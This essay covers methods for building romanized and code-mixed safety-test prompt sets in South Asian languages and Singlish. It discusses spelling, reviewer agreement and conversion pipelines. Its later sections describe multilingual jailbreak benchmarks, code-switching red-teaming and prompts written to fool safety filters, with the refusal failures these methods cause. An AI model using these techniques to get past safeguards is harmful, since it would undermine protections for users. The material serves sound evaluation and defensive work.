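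The readers could use the rest of the sentence, and software benefits from it too. When Roark and colleagues converted romanized Hindi one word at a time, their simplest system got 24.6% of words wrong. A system that also took into account which words were likely to occur together got 11.0% wrong. In Bengali, the same change cut errors from 35.0% to 18.6%.

Modern language models seem to convert romanized text into native script well enough to recover most of the performance lost to romanization. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the romanized WhatsApp messages from the maternal health service before a model sorted them by urgency. GPT-4o's sorting score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 out of 100, and the score of Qwen3-80B, an open model, rose from 70.5 to 78.0. On messages sent in native script, the two models scored 78.5 and 78.2. The gains after conversion show that the romanized messages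 still contained the meaning the models needed.

The results for ISO 15919 and ITRANS are further evidence that lost information alone does not explain the models' errors. Both schemes keep the distinctions that the Avro-style spelling loses, yet two of the three models did much worse with them. Unfamiliar spelling is probably a large part of the problem. This is a reason to collect the spellings people use when building a safety dataset, because a model that has learned one spelling of a word may still fail on others.

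### Four ways to handle spelling

The simplest instruction is to spell as you would in a text message. It produces the most realistic prompts, and writers need no training. The annotators who romanized Dakshina's sentences had roughly this instruction, and one of them wrote *km* for *kam* in a Wikipedia sentence. But the prompts are hard to search and compare. If one person writes all the fraud prompts and another writes all the hate prompts, an apparent difference between the two hazards could come from the writers' spelling. Assigning several writers to each hazard reduces this risk.

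A written spelling guide, with rules such as "use *aa* for every long *a*", makes the prompts consistent, which is useful in an experiment that needs to change only the script. But writers have to learn the rules and check their work against them, and the resulting spelling is not one that anyone normally uses. Tattle Civic Tech warns that "overly strict guidelines and definitions can stifle creativity". It was discussing what experts wrote rather than how they spelled, but a writer who has to check every vowel will probably find it harder to sound like an angry neighbour or a worried tenant.

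Some teams may want to collect several spellings of each prompt to check whether a model answers one spelling safely and another unsafely. The best way is probably to have different people type the whole sentence after hearing it, since anyone who sees a romanized version is likely to copy parts of it. Their versions should count as one request in the score, or requests with more versions would carry more weight.

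Collecting extra spellings costs money and exposes more people to the harmful text. TukaBench's reviewers received $0.40 for each mixed prompt. At that rate, three more versions of 1,000 prompts would cost $1,200. A team that only wants to know how much its writers' spelling varies can use harmless sentences, which avoids the exposure and most of the cost.

The remaining policy is to let people type however they like and normalise the text afterwards by converting it to a single standard form. Tattle's translator did this after each workshop, using free online tools to turn the experts' romanized Hindi into Devanagari.

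Letting the experts type in Latin letters was a sensible way to get their ideas quickly, and MLCommons had asked for prompts in Hindi, not samples of Hindi typing. But Tattle doesn't report how many prompts began in Latin letters, and nobody can recover the romanized forms from the final set, because an expert could have typed चाबी as *chabi*, *chaabi* or *chabhi*. A model's score on the finished prompts also doesn't measure how it would have handled the messages as the experts typed them.

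Normalising is harder still for Arabic. Roark and colleagues note that the spoken dialects have no standard spelling in Arabic script either, so a team that converts Arabizi to Arabic script also has to choose a spelling system for the converted text.

### Keep what the writer typed

A team can keep both realistic spelling and searchable text by storing several versions of each prompt. The main copy should be exactly what the writer typed, including typing errors, digits, capitals, missing spaces and emojis. The dataset can also include a version in native script for searching and finding duplicates, and an English translation for colleagues who don't read the language. A few thousand extra sentences take almost no storage space, and writers asked months later won't reliably remember what they originally typed.

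The native-script copy needs its own rules. Jawad and colleagues told their annotators to preserve dialect pronunciation rather than silently change it to standard Bangla, and to correct only obvious errors made by the conversion software. Without this rule, an annotator trying to help might change the Noakhali speaker's *aitchi* to the standard form, and anyone using the native-script copy would not know that the prompt was in dialect.

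It also helps to record what kind of keyboard the writer used and whether autocorrect was on. The writer's broad region is useful for interpreting the spelling, but a village or college could identify someone with a recognisable way of typing.

The software that handles the prompts can make small changes to the text. A spreadsheet may capitalise the first word, a web form may delete emojis, and a cleaning script may remove repeated letters. Before the real writing starts, someone should send a few harmless messages through the whole process, from a writer's phone to the finished file, and check that they come out unchanged.

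### How much English should writers mix in?

Deciding how much English to ask for raises the same problem as spelling. A fixed rule makes the prompts easier to compare, but people don't follow one when they text. The obvious measure is the share of English words. In *meri key kho gayi hai aur door locked hai, andar kaise jaun?*, 3 of the 12 words (25%) are English.

Counting the English words in a sentence doesn't show whether the mix is natural. *My chabi kho gayi hai and darwaze on tala laga hai* has three English words out of 11, and a natural mix could have about the same share. But this sentence sounds wrong to a Hindi speaker because it uses English for small grammatical words, such as "on" where Hindi needs *par*.

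The number of English words in a code-mixed text is uncertain because many have become ordinary Hindi or Bangla words. Romanization makes them harder to count, since most English words get their English spelling back. In Dakshina, for example, annotators romanized the English word "temple", written in Tamil script, three times as *temple* and once as *tempil*. Once a whole sentence is in Latin letters, readers can't see which words the original writer treated as foreign. One Bengali sentence about computers originally had "clear" in Latin letters and "terminal" and "texts" in Bengali script, but the romanized version shows all three as English. A team should therefore agree on whether words like *bus*, *ticket* and *mobile* count as English before comparing the share of English words in different texts.

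Published projects offer little guidance. Tattle let its experts use English but set no rule for how much. Jawad and colleagues removed sentences with heavy mixing because too much English made the dialect hard to identify. Only 1–5% of the remaining sentences contained an English loanword in Bengali script. That rule made sense for studying dialects, but in a safety dataset it would remove many of the Banglish messages that the team wanted.

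The writers' own habits are a better reference point, and the harmless messages they sent when they applied can serve as a baseline for their prompts. If those messages average 25% English but the same people's prompts average 5%, the writers have probably switched to the Hindi they think a researcher wants, and the instructions need changing. The same comparison works for spelling. Someone who texted *gyi* and *andr* in March but writes *gayi* and *andar* in every prompt in April is tidying up their spelling.

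## How is the quality of the prompts checked?

When MLCommons commissioned Hindi prompts for AILuminate from Tattle Civic Tech, it said it would assess them on three qualities. Diversity means the set isn't full of duplicates and small variations on one idea. Construct validity means each prompt fits the hazard it is meant to test. External validity means somebody might really send the prompts.

| Quality | What Tattle did |
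|---|---|
| Diversity | Counted the identities and crimes that the prompts covered |
| Construct validity | Had one staff member read each prompt and decide whether it fitted the hazard |
| External validity | Relied on the experts' experience of real cases |

The evidence for realism is the weakest of the three. Experts wrote fewer than half of the finished prompts in full, so their experience is little evidence that the template prompts sound natural. Tattle says it lacked the time and money to have the experts review each other's work.

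MLCommons had volunteers spot-check its main suppliers' prompts for realism. The 15 volunteers that Ghosh and colleagues describe each read 30 to 50 prompts, for a total of 450 to 750 across four languages, or perhaps 150 per language. A random sample of 150 will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects a tenth of the prompts, but it has a 22% chance (0.99^150) of missing one that affects one in a hundred.

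### What software misses

Teams often use software to clean text before anyone reads it, but most of these tools are built for one language in its usual script. An English spell-checker recognises *key*, *door* and *locked* in the locked-out person's message and underlines most of the rest. A Hindi spell-checker is usually built for Devanagari. Neither can show whether *ky* is a typing error or this person's usual spelling of "what".

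Language detectors can do more damage because teams use them to delete text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) built a collection of Kazakh text, which today is normally written in Cyrillic, and kept only passages that a detector labelled as Cyrillic Kazakh with at least 90% confidence. This was sensible for news and encyclopedia articles, but a similar rule that kept only Devanagari Hindi would delete every romanized prompt.

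The filters also let a lot of bad text through, so someone who reads the language still has to check it. After the cleaning, Ozaman, a native speaker, read 52 of the supposedly human-written passages and judged only 33 valid. Of the rest, twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two were website boilerplate or partly Russian.

Prompt length is simple to check automatically in any script. Ghosh and colleagues compared the lengths of their prompts with those of messages that real people had sent to chatbots. A team collecting romanized prompts could do the same with real romanized messages, and prompts three times as long as those messages would be a warning sign.

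### Duplicates in disguise

Ozaman also removed near-duplicates, using a measure called Jaccard similarity with a threshold of 0.8. A simple version compares whole words instead of counting letter changes:

similarity = words in both texts ÷ different words in the two texts combined

Two harmless pairs show what happens with romanized Hindi.

| Pair | Words in both | Different words | Similarity |
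|---|---|---|---|
| *meri chabi kho gayi hai* / *meri chaabi kho gai hai* | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| *mere bhai ne charger wapas nahi kiya* / *mere dost ne charger wapas nahi kiya* | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |

The first pair is one sentence ("my key is lost") in two spellings. The second pair comes from a template, with "brother" changed to "friend". A threshold of 0.8 keeps all four sentences. Lowering it to 0.4 will catch the respelled sentence but also delete many prompts that merely share common words. As with letter counts, comparing native-script copies solves the spelling problem. Templates are easier to handle if writers have to declare them. Ghosh and colleagues required suppliers to submit the template whenever they generated prompts from one.

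Neither method catches two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. To find such pairs, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Plotting the embeddings produces a map of the collection. But a model that knows little romanized Hindi may group prompts by spelling instead of meaning, and the map will show variety that isn't there. A team can test this by adding a few harmless requests, each written in English, Devanagari Hindi and romanized Hindi. If the three versions of a request are far apart on the map, it isn't much use.

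Some repetition comes from the project itself. Every month Rastogi and colleagues told the PLACES supervisors which terms students were overusing, such as "red paint" and "red wine". The team's workshops had used similar examples. A weekly word count would catch such copying early, although it may miss a popular word that is spelled several ways in romanized text.

### When one person writes too much

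An embedding map also helped Rastogi and colleagues notice the dominant contributor to the Adversarial Nibbler contest. A large group of the contest's prompts lay far from anything in PLACES, and most of that group came from that person.

A count of contributors can't reveal this. A better figure, which ecologists use for species, is the effective number of writers:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of each writer's share, squared)

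If the contest's 104 contributors had each written the same amount, the effective number would be 104. If one of them had written 40% and the others had shared the rest equally, it would be about 6. (The 40% is only an illustration.)

Having one writer produce too many of the prompts is a bigger problem in mixed and romanized text, because the dataset takes on that person's spelling and style of mixing languages as well as their ideas. A model could then fail the test because it struggles with one person's spellings, such as *andr* and *kse*. The simplest protection is for the team to cap each writer's share of the prompts, for example at 5%, and announce the cap before the work starts.

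All these checks require knowing who wrote each prompt. The processing error at the Karnataka site left about 4,370 of its records with no known writer. Nobody can check those records for a dominant contributor, or remove one person's work if it turns out to be copied. Nor can anyone keep each writer's prompts entirely in either the training set or the test set, so a guard model might score well partly because it was trained on the same writers' habits. If the software added a random code for each writer to every prompt at submission, the team could do all these checks without revealing names. The team should look for missing codes in the first week.

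### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Whether a prompt fits its hazard or sounds natural is a matter of judgement, so teams often have two people label the same prompts separately. But two people can agree by luck. If each of them calls half the prompts natural at random, they will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

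Islam and colleagues had two native speakers of Bangla label 143 of BanglaSafe's machine-drafted prompts. The first question was which register each prompt used: formal, polite colloquial, casual Banglish, official, or "not applicable" for English prompts. The two agreed on 134 prompts (93.7%), and kappa was 0.915. These figures imply that p_e was about 0.26:

kappa = (0.937 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 0.915

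This is very high, but the English prompts made it easier to achieve. They make up two-fifths of the machine-drafted set, and it is easy to label an English sentence "not applicable". If the sample had the same proportion, about 57 of its 143 prompts were English. The nine disagreements would all be among the other 86, so agreement on those would be 90%. If the three Bangla registers were equally common, p_e would be a third and kappa about 0.84.

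That is still good evidence that Bangla speakers can tell these registers apart, but the prompts may have been unusually clear examples because the model that drafted them had instructions about pronouns and verb endings for each register. The sample included none of the 309 prompts that a native speaker wrote.

### Why kappa fails when almost everything is harmful

The second question was whether each prompt described a real harm from one of the benchmark's categories. The reviewers agreed on 136 of 143 prompts (95.1%). On the other seven, one reviewer called the prompt harmful and the other didn't. Islam and colleagues don't report kappa for this question, and a calculation shows why it would have been misleading.

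Suppose that both reviewers called all 136 of those prompts harmful, which is plausible in a set of harmful prompts. Suppose also that one reviewer called three of the remaining seven harmless and the other called the other four harmless. The first reviewer then used "harmful" for 140 prompts and the second for 139. The agreement expected by chance is:

p_e = (140 ÷ 143 × 139 ÷ 143) + (3 ÷ 143 × 4 ÷ 143) = 0.952

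Observed agreement is 0.951, so:

kappa = (0.951 − 0.952) ÷ (1 − 0.952) ≈ −0.02

If one reviewer had made all seven "harmless" judgements, kappa would be exactly zero. The reviewers would appear to have done no better than chance despite agreeing 95% of the time, because there were no clearly harmless prompts on which they could show that they knew the difference. If they had agreed that five of the 136 prompts were harmless, kappa would rise to 0.56. Kappa depends so heavily on those five prompts that it is a poor measure of agreement on the other 138, so the raw agreement is more informative here.

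Raw agreement can also mislead, because two reviewers who labelled every prompt harmful without reading it would score 100%. Mixing harmless prompts into the sample solves this. If half the prompts are everyday questions, such as ones about lost keys or late trains, careless reviewers' mistakes will show, and kappa becomes meaningful again.

A guard model is a poor choice for this check because it would remove the harmful prompts that it fails to recognise, which are some of the most useful ones in a test. Islam and colleagues ran two guards on the BanglaSafe prompts, without any answers attached. LlamaGuard 4 flagged 81.5% of them as unsafe and GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 89.1%. The kappa between the two was only 0.159, which at those rates means they agreed on about 79% of the prompts. Using either guard as a filter would remove between a tenth and a fifth of the set.

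Some prompts also fit more than one hazard. Tattle points out that an insult to someone's caste can include a threat of sexual violence, and recommends allowing several categories per prompt. Otherwise two reviewers who understand a prompt the same way may still give it different labels.

### When native speakers disagree about what sounds native

The third question was about cultural authenticity, meaning whether a native speaker would plausibly write the prompt in that register. Agreement fell to 51.7% (74 of 143 prompts). If this was a yes-or-no question, kappa could have been at most 0.22, however the answers were distributed.

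Islam and colleagues found that the 69 disagreements were concentrated in prompts containing English, such as Banglish messages, official prompts with English names of organisations, and newspaper-style prompts with English nouns. They call this a "definitional split, not annotation noise". They seem right that it isn't noise, since careless reviewers would have disagreed about all kinds of prompts. But under the written instructions, reviewers should already have counted ordinary code-mixing and English names as authentic. Either one reviewer didn't apply that rule, or the two disagreed about which mixing is ordinary. Either problem needed another round of labelling.

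The obvious ways to resolve a split like this would harm a mixed-language dataset. Keeping only the prompts that both reviewers accept would remove at least 69 of the 143, including many of the Banglish ones. If a third person broke each tie, the labels would mostly reflect that person's view of English words.

It would be better to have the reviewers discuss about ten disputed prompts and find out what they disagree about. "Is this authentic?" combines several questions. A reviewer may think a student would type the sentence but an official wouldn't, or may accept the English but object to a verb. The team can then ask separately whether someone would send this message, who would send it, and which words sound wrong. New reviewers should answer these questions, because the original reviewers have already argued about them.

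Some disagreement will remain, and it may reflect real differences between speakers. A retired teacher and a 19-year-old gamer can both be native speakers and disagree about whether people mix this much English. The dataset should keep both labels, along with the reviewers' ages and regions, so that anyone using it can compare results with and without the disputed prompts. Researchers have studied disagreement about mixed text before. In *Quality Evaluation of the Low-Resource Synthetically Generated Code-Mixed Hinglish Text*, Srivastava and Singh (2021) had people rate machine-made Hindi-English sentences and then challenged other teams to predict where the raters would disagree.

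The two BanglaSafe reviewers were also authors of the paper. They worked separately and didn't see each other's labels, but they knew what the benchmark was meant to show and had probably discussed its registers for months. They may therefore have agreed on register and harm more often than outside reviewers would. Their shared work on the project also makes their disagreement over English more striking. Islam and colleagues paid one outside annotator for a separate check of models' answers, and they should have had an outsider check the prompts too.

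### How many people should read each prompt?

Tattle had one staff member review each prompt and says that an odd number of experts would have been better. An odd number prevents ties. It also catches more mistakes, provided that the reviewers don't all make the same ones. If each reviewer independently spots 80% of unsuitable prompts, a majority of three will spot about 90%:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

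Having three people review each of 2,014 prompts would take 6,042 readings, each of which exposes someone to harmful text. A design that needs fewer readings has two people review each prompt and a third, called an adjudicator, read it only when they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, this always gives the same result as a majority of three. If 5% of prompts needed an adjudicator, as with judgments about harm in BanglaSafe, the total would be about 4,130 readings. A senior member of the BanglaSafe research team adjudicated its seven disagreements about harm. An adjudicator from outside the team would have been more convincing, and writing down the reason for each decision would help later reviewers decide similar cases the same way.

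Reviewers of code-mixed text should differ in age, region and schooling, because three graduates from one city may all reject a spelling that is normal 500 kilometres away. Writers shouldn't review their own prompts, and reviewers shouldn't know who wrote a prompt, particularly if the writer is their teacher or supervisor.

Before the main work, each writer can produce about ten trial prompts on a mild topic and discuss them with a reviewer. The reviewer can then see whether the writer has understood the hazard and types naturally, while the instructions are still easy to change. The team should pay everyone who does the trial, including people it doesn't hire.

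Gold items are prompts with a known correct label, which the team hides among the others to see whether reviewers are paying attention. *My chabi kho gayi hai and darwaze on tala laga hai* would make a good one, since Hindi speakers should reject its use of "and" and "on". Someone guessing on ten yes-or-no gold items has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. The team should use only items that a varied group of speakers already agrees on. If the gold items reflect one person's opinion about how much English is too much, the team will dismiss reviewers for speaking differently. Gold items don't work for writers, because a writing task has no single correct answer.

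### Did a person write it?

A writer can now ask a chatbot for 50 prompts and submit them as their own. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 to find out how common this is in paid online work. Of the 100 who had paid online workers to write free text, 44 had noticed machine-written answers. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

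The 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't show how many of the answers were machine-written. Researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to take part, while others may have received machine-written text without noticing. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of workers used language models for writing tasks, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used one to answer open-ended questions.

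The rate could be higher or lower for harmful prompts, which these figures don't cover. Writers have an extra reason to give a chatbot work that upsets them, but many chatbots will refuse to do it.

The 44 researchers mostly relied on their own impressions. The most common signs, each mentioned by 28 of them, were a style that resembled AI writing and unusually fast work. Only five used detection software. Caution about such software seems wise, especially for languages other than English.

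Ozaman tested five public AI-text detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh text from before ChatGPT and on newer machine-written text. One wrongly flagged 81.4% of the human passages, and another flagged nothing. When Ozaman adjusted the detectors to flag about 1% of human text, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

Detectors that Ozaman trained on Kazakh did far better, but short texts remained a problem. At its standard setting, one of them wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of 50-word extracts. The mixed version of the locked-out person's request is even shorter, at 12 words. After software converted the text into Kazakhstan's planned Latin alphabet, every detector failed unless it had special handling for the script.

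That conversion followed fixed rules, so the test doesn't show how well detectors would handle people's own spellings. *IndicDetect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, doesn't show this either, since the researchers acknowledge that their data may not represent mixed or transliterated text. Until someone tests a detector on short romanized messages, its result is not a good reason to accuse anyone of submitting machine-written ones.

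Human readers can sometimes spot prompts written by a chatbot. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, annotators noticed that models often put Devanagari into Hindi-English text that people would type entirely in Latin letters, and tended to make the text more polished than the original. So a casual message that is half in Devanagari and has perfect grammar is worth checking. But a writer can ask the chatbot for Latin letters, and the annotators found that models' short romanized Bengali sentences were often close to what native speakers write.

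A sudden change in one person's habits is a stronger clue. If someone writes *gyi* and *andr* in harmless trial messages, then submits 40 prompts with flawless, consistent spelling within ten minutes, the team should ask what happened. There may be an innocent reason, such as a new phone with autocorrect or a wish to look professional.

Preventing writers from using chatbots is probably more effective than detecting it afterwards. Some of the researchers in the survey recommended short, meaningful tasks with fair pay, and one preferred a small in-house group whose work the team regularly checks. Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest restricting a task to phones, where copying from a chatbot takes more effort. This suits romanized prompts particularly well, because many people type them on phones anyway. Blocking copy and paste also adds some effort, although a determined writer can retype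 the text. It is less clear whether warnings help, because they may give people the idea of using a chatbot.

When they found machine-written answers, 17 of the 44 researchers rejected the work, and seven withheld payment. A team that only suspects machine writing should pay the writer, mark the prompts as doubtful and leave them out of the main test set. It can then calculate the models' scores with and without them. If the scores barely change, the team doesn't need to find out whether a machine wrote the prompts.

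## How are English prompts turned into mixed or romanized ones?

Converting existing harmful requests, usually from English, avoids much of the work described so far because nobody has to spend weeks inventing new ones. It is also cheap and produces pairs of the same request in different forms, but comparing them is only fair if the conversion preserved the meaning.

### Translation by people

Human translators produced MultiJail, an early multilingual collection that later projects still draw on. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, took 15 English prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming data. They had used Google Translate for a pilot study in 30 languages, but to avoid translation errors they had native speakers translate the full set into nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Swahili.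 Other native speakers then checked a random sample, with a target pass rate of over 97%, though a 97% rate would still leave about nine of the 315 prompts in each language faulty.

Human translators can find the right slang for a harmful request. But Deng and colleagues told the translators of their MultiJail dataset to preserve the original meaning, so a request about an American problem is still about that problem in Bengali. MultiJail also has no mixed or romanized prompts, and its Arabic and Bengali prompts are written only in their native scripts.

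### Swapping words by rule

For their Bangla guard model, Kabir and colleagues used software to make a mixed version of each prompt:

1. Choose a second language: English for 60% of the prompts, Hindi for 25% and Urdu for 15%.
2. Translate the whole prompt into that language with NLLB-200, a machine translation model.
3. Run SimAlign, a program that matches words in the original with their counterparts in the translation.
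4. Draw a random rate between 0.35 and 0.50, and replace that share of the matched words with their counterparts. Leave everything else in place.

The same rule works on any pair of languages. The example below is a harmless ten-word sentence in romanized Hindi that means "My key has gone missing, I am outside the house."

| meri | chabi | kho | gayi | hai | main | ghar | ke | bahar | hoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
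| my | key | missing | gone | has | I | house | – | outside | am |

Nine words have an English counterpart. At a rate of 0.40, the program replaces four of them (9 × 0.40 = 3.6, rounded to 4). If it happens to pick *chabi*, *hai*, *main* and *bahar*, the result is *meri key kho gayi has, I ghar ke outside hoon*.

Hindi speakers often say "key", so that replacement works. But "has" can't replace *hai* at the end of a Hindi verb, and "I" doesn't go with *hoon*. Choosing a different four words at random wouldn't solve the problem, because only *chabi*, *ghar* and *bahar* are neither pronouns nor parts of a verb. At least one of the four would always be a word that a Hindi speaker would keep in Hindi.

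Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the grammar of natural mixing. They say it preserves the meaning of each prompt, but it fails to in one of their own sample records, a harmless customer complaint. The original asks *Bikretar kache kibhabe sohayota chaibo?* ("How should I ask the seller for help?"). With its Bangla words put into Latin letters, the mixed version reads *seller kache kibhabe for chaibo?* The software evidently matched *sohayota* ("help") with the "for" in "ask for help", so the customer no longer asks for help. "Seller" has also lost the ending that *kache* ("to") requires.

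The complaint is still harmless without the lost word, but a harmful prompt could lose the word that made it harmful and keep its old label. One sample can't show how often this happens. A Bangla speaker could find out by reading a couple of hundred of the mixed prompts.

The mixed prompts also look unlike phone messages. Their Hindi words are in Devanagari and their Urdu words in Arabic script, surrounded by Bengali script, but someone who adds a Hindi phrase to a Bangla message probably doesn't change keyboards to do it. The mix of scripts affects 820 of the 2,049 mixed test prompts, or 40%.

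### Rules that choose the words

*Indi-RomCoM*, the benchmark of romanized instructions in four Indian languages, uses a more careful rule that sorts words into five categories and replaces English words with Indian ones depending on their category. The categories draw on linguistic theories of mixing. One, the Matrix Language Frame, holds that one language supplies the grammar of a sentence while the other mainly contributes content words. Under this theory, a Hindi sentence can use "key" in place of *chabi*, but not "has" in place of *hai*.

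The benchmark has three levels of mixing, named 25%, 50% and 75%, but by its own measure the average share of words replaced was 25%, 29% and 36%. The share also varied by task. At the 75% level, the rule replaced 9% of the words in product reviews and 98% in toxic prompts. Even at the lowest level, it replaced 85% of the words in toxic prompts, so the benchmark provides little evidence about light mixing for the task closest to safety.

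In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) swapped words for a different purpose. They paired each of 385 harmful English prompts with a harmless prompt of the same structure, found the stretch of words that differed, and translated only that stretch. This puts the foreign words exactly where the harm is, which is useful for studying how a model detects harm.

People don't choose which words to mix by finding where two sentences differ. Translating the differing words one at a time can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose two harmless sentences differ only in the words "losing my key", as in "How do I get in after losing my key?" Translating those words one at a time into Hindi gives *How do I get in after khona meri chabi?*, but a Hindi speaker would put the verb last (*meri chabi khona*). The Japanese example that Ifebi and colleagues publish also has Japanese words in English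 order.

### Changing only the script

For the romanized form, Kabir and colleagues gave each original Bangla prompt to a translation model for Indian languages with the instruction "Transliterate the following text into Bangla (Roman)". The results contain no Bengali letters, and the average length stays at 23.6 words. Transliteration changes the text much less than swapping words does, so it is less likely to damage the meaning.

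It also does not change the register. The sample complaint begins *Samagrik sthayitwo niye osontushto* ("Dissatisfied with the overall durability"), which is formal written Bangla in Latin letters. A customer texting a shop would probably choose simpler words and shorten some of them.

The model romanized the original prompts, not the mixed ones, so none of the three forms adds English words to romanized Bangla, although people who mix the two languages often type that way. *Indi-RomCoM* comes closer to how they type, because it mixes first and then converts everything to Latin letters.

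Minionese also has a romanized form, which Google Translate and a script converter produced. The benchmark's total of 55,440 prompts comes from a simple multiplication:

385 pairs × 2 prompts × 4 forms × 18 languages = 55,440

The other three forms are full translations, partly translated prompts, and text translated back and forth between the languages with Google Translate. The romanized category contains 13,860 prompts, a quarter of the total, but only six of the 18 languages (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian) normally use a non-Latin script. Romanization is therefore meaningful for only 4,620 prompts. The Spanish and French prompts were instead converted into a form that uses Cyrillic letters, and the remaining ten languages were already in Latin letters.

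One result from those ten looks wrong. The model Qwen complied with 75% of the translated Yoruba prompts but none of the "romanized" ones. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so the two sets should be almost the same. The converter may have removed accent marks, but the drop needs explaining before anyone treats these Yoruba scores as evidence about romanization.

### Asking a language model to mix

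A language model can write a whole mixed sentence instead of replacing words one by one. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) gave GPT-4o the ten parallel versions of each MultiJail prompt, explained what code-mixing is and asked for a mixed query. The resulting 315 queries averaged 7.8 languages each. English made up about a fifth of the text, and the other nine languages had roughly equal shares.

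A harmless request in this style might be 我的 *key* 잃어버렸어, *come entro?*, with "my" in Chinese, "lost" in Korean and "how do I get in?" in Italian. Hardly anyone could read it, let alone type it. Prompts like this can still test whether an attacker could confuse a model, but they are a poor way to learn how the model treats ordinary bilingual people.

Yoo and colleagues argue that naturalness is less of a concern because mixed text is inherently incomplete. This is hard to accept, since Hindi speakers readily mix in the English word "key" but not "has". In a later experiment that is closer to real use, they had GPT-4o mix all 45 possible pairs of the ten languages, nine of which include English. The 315 English-Bengali queries would be the best place to look for messages somebody might send.

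To test whether human translation was worthwhile, they also made a second version in which language models translated the English prompts before the mixing. All six models they tested gave fewer unsafe answers to the machine-translated queries than to the human-translated ones, though for one the difference was only 0.01 points. GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe answers fell from 29.5% to 22.7%. Five of the six also understood the machine-translated queries more often.

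Yoo and colleagues suspect that the human translators used slang and indirect wording, whereas the machines used plain, formal words that a model can easily recognise as harmful. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible. It would mean that some of a human translator's work remains even after software breaks up the sentence.

A drawback of reusing MultiJail is that models may already have been trained on its prompts, most of which come from data that Anthropic published in 2022. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, gave unsafe answers to only 3% of the ten-language queries, compared with 26–47% for the other five models. Yoo and colleagues think Anthropic may have trained Claude on the original prompts. Kabir and colleagues also used MultiJail's Bangla prompts, so a romanized test can contain requests published four years earlier.

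### Machine drafts, native corrections

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a volunteer project by Expedition Aya Team 24, a group of seven people. To avoid stale prompts, the team collected recent news about seven kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and hate speech. Their software turned this news into harmful prompts that mix English with Hindi or Romanian. Native and near-native speakers then checked the prompts by hand, and the team removed duplicates.

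The base model, Tiny Aya Global, gave confused replies to about 30% of the mixed prompts, such as translating the request or answering in the wrong language. A test with only two categories, safe and unsafe, would have scored the model as 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the prompts. Cohere Labs attributes the confusion to the model, but some of it could also come from odd machine-made mixing that reviewers missed. A comparison with prompts written by bilingual people would help separate the two causes.

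*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) started from text that was already mixed. Its benchmark, RabakBench, is about Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Of its 1,341 Singlish examples, 1,048 are comments from local web forums or variations on them, which the team often reworded as requests to a chatbot. For the other 293, one language model wrote prompts to fool safety filters and a second criticised them. A human reviewer removed anything nonsensical or out of place in Singapore.

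The reviewer was necessary because Singlish has its own grammar, which a model will not reproduce by simply breaking the rules of English. One of the published instructions to the model includes "do not use proper grammar" along with a request to sound natural.

Chua and colleagues then translated the set into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Translation software often softens insults, so they first asked language professionals to agree on 20 good translations per language. The professionals chose among machine drafts or wrote their own, cut these to a shortlist, and voted for a final version. GPT-4o mini used each language's 20 translations as a guide when it translated all 1,341 examples.

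This lets a small amount of expert work cover many prompts. A similar method might improve romanization. A team could give a model 20 harmless messages that people actually typed, with their dropped letters and uneven spelling, instead of only telling it to change the script.

The translations kept the safety labels of the Singlish originals, but a label can become wrong in translation when the meaning depends on local usage. For instance, Singaporeans may talk about jumping onto the train tracks just to express frustration, while someone reading the same words in Tamil could take them literally.

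### How much did people check?

Human checking varied widely, and a large dataset isn't necessarily a well-checked one.

| Source | Form produced | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Full translations | A random sample |
| Kabir and colleagues | Mixed; romanized | Nothing |
| *Indi-RomCoM* | Mixed and romanized | Samples at every level of mixing |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Partly translated; romanized | Only the harmless English twins |
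| Yoo and colleagues | Up to ten languages in one query | No check of the queries described |
| Cohere Labs | English mixed with Hindi or Romanian | The generated prompts |
| Chua and colleagues | Singlish; full translations | Singlish prompts, 20 translations per language and a sample of the rest |

Checking a sample reveals common faults but leaves most of the bad prompts in the dataset. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a fault. For *Indi-RomCoM*, two people per language rated whether the prompts sounded natural. Agreement was close for Gujarati (a kappa of 0.91) but much weaker for Bengali (0.48).

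Some teams use software to check the conversion instead. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) describes a system that makes three translations of each English prompt, translates them back into English (back-translation) and scores the candidates. It keeps the best one, or none if all three fail. Back-translation can catch a prompt that has lost its meaning, such as the complaint that no longer asks for help.

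Back-translation is much worse at catching unnatural language. A good translation model would probably turn *meri key kho gayi has* into "my key has gone missing", so the sentence would pass the check. The model may also undo its own mistakes when translating back into English.

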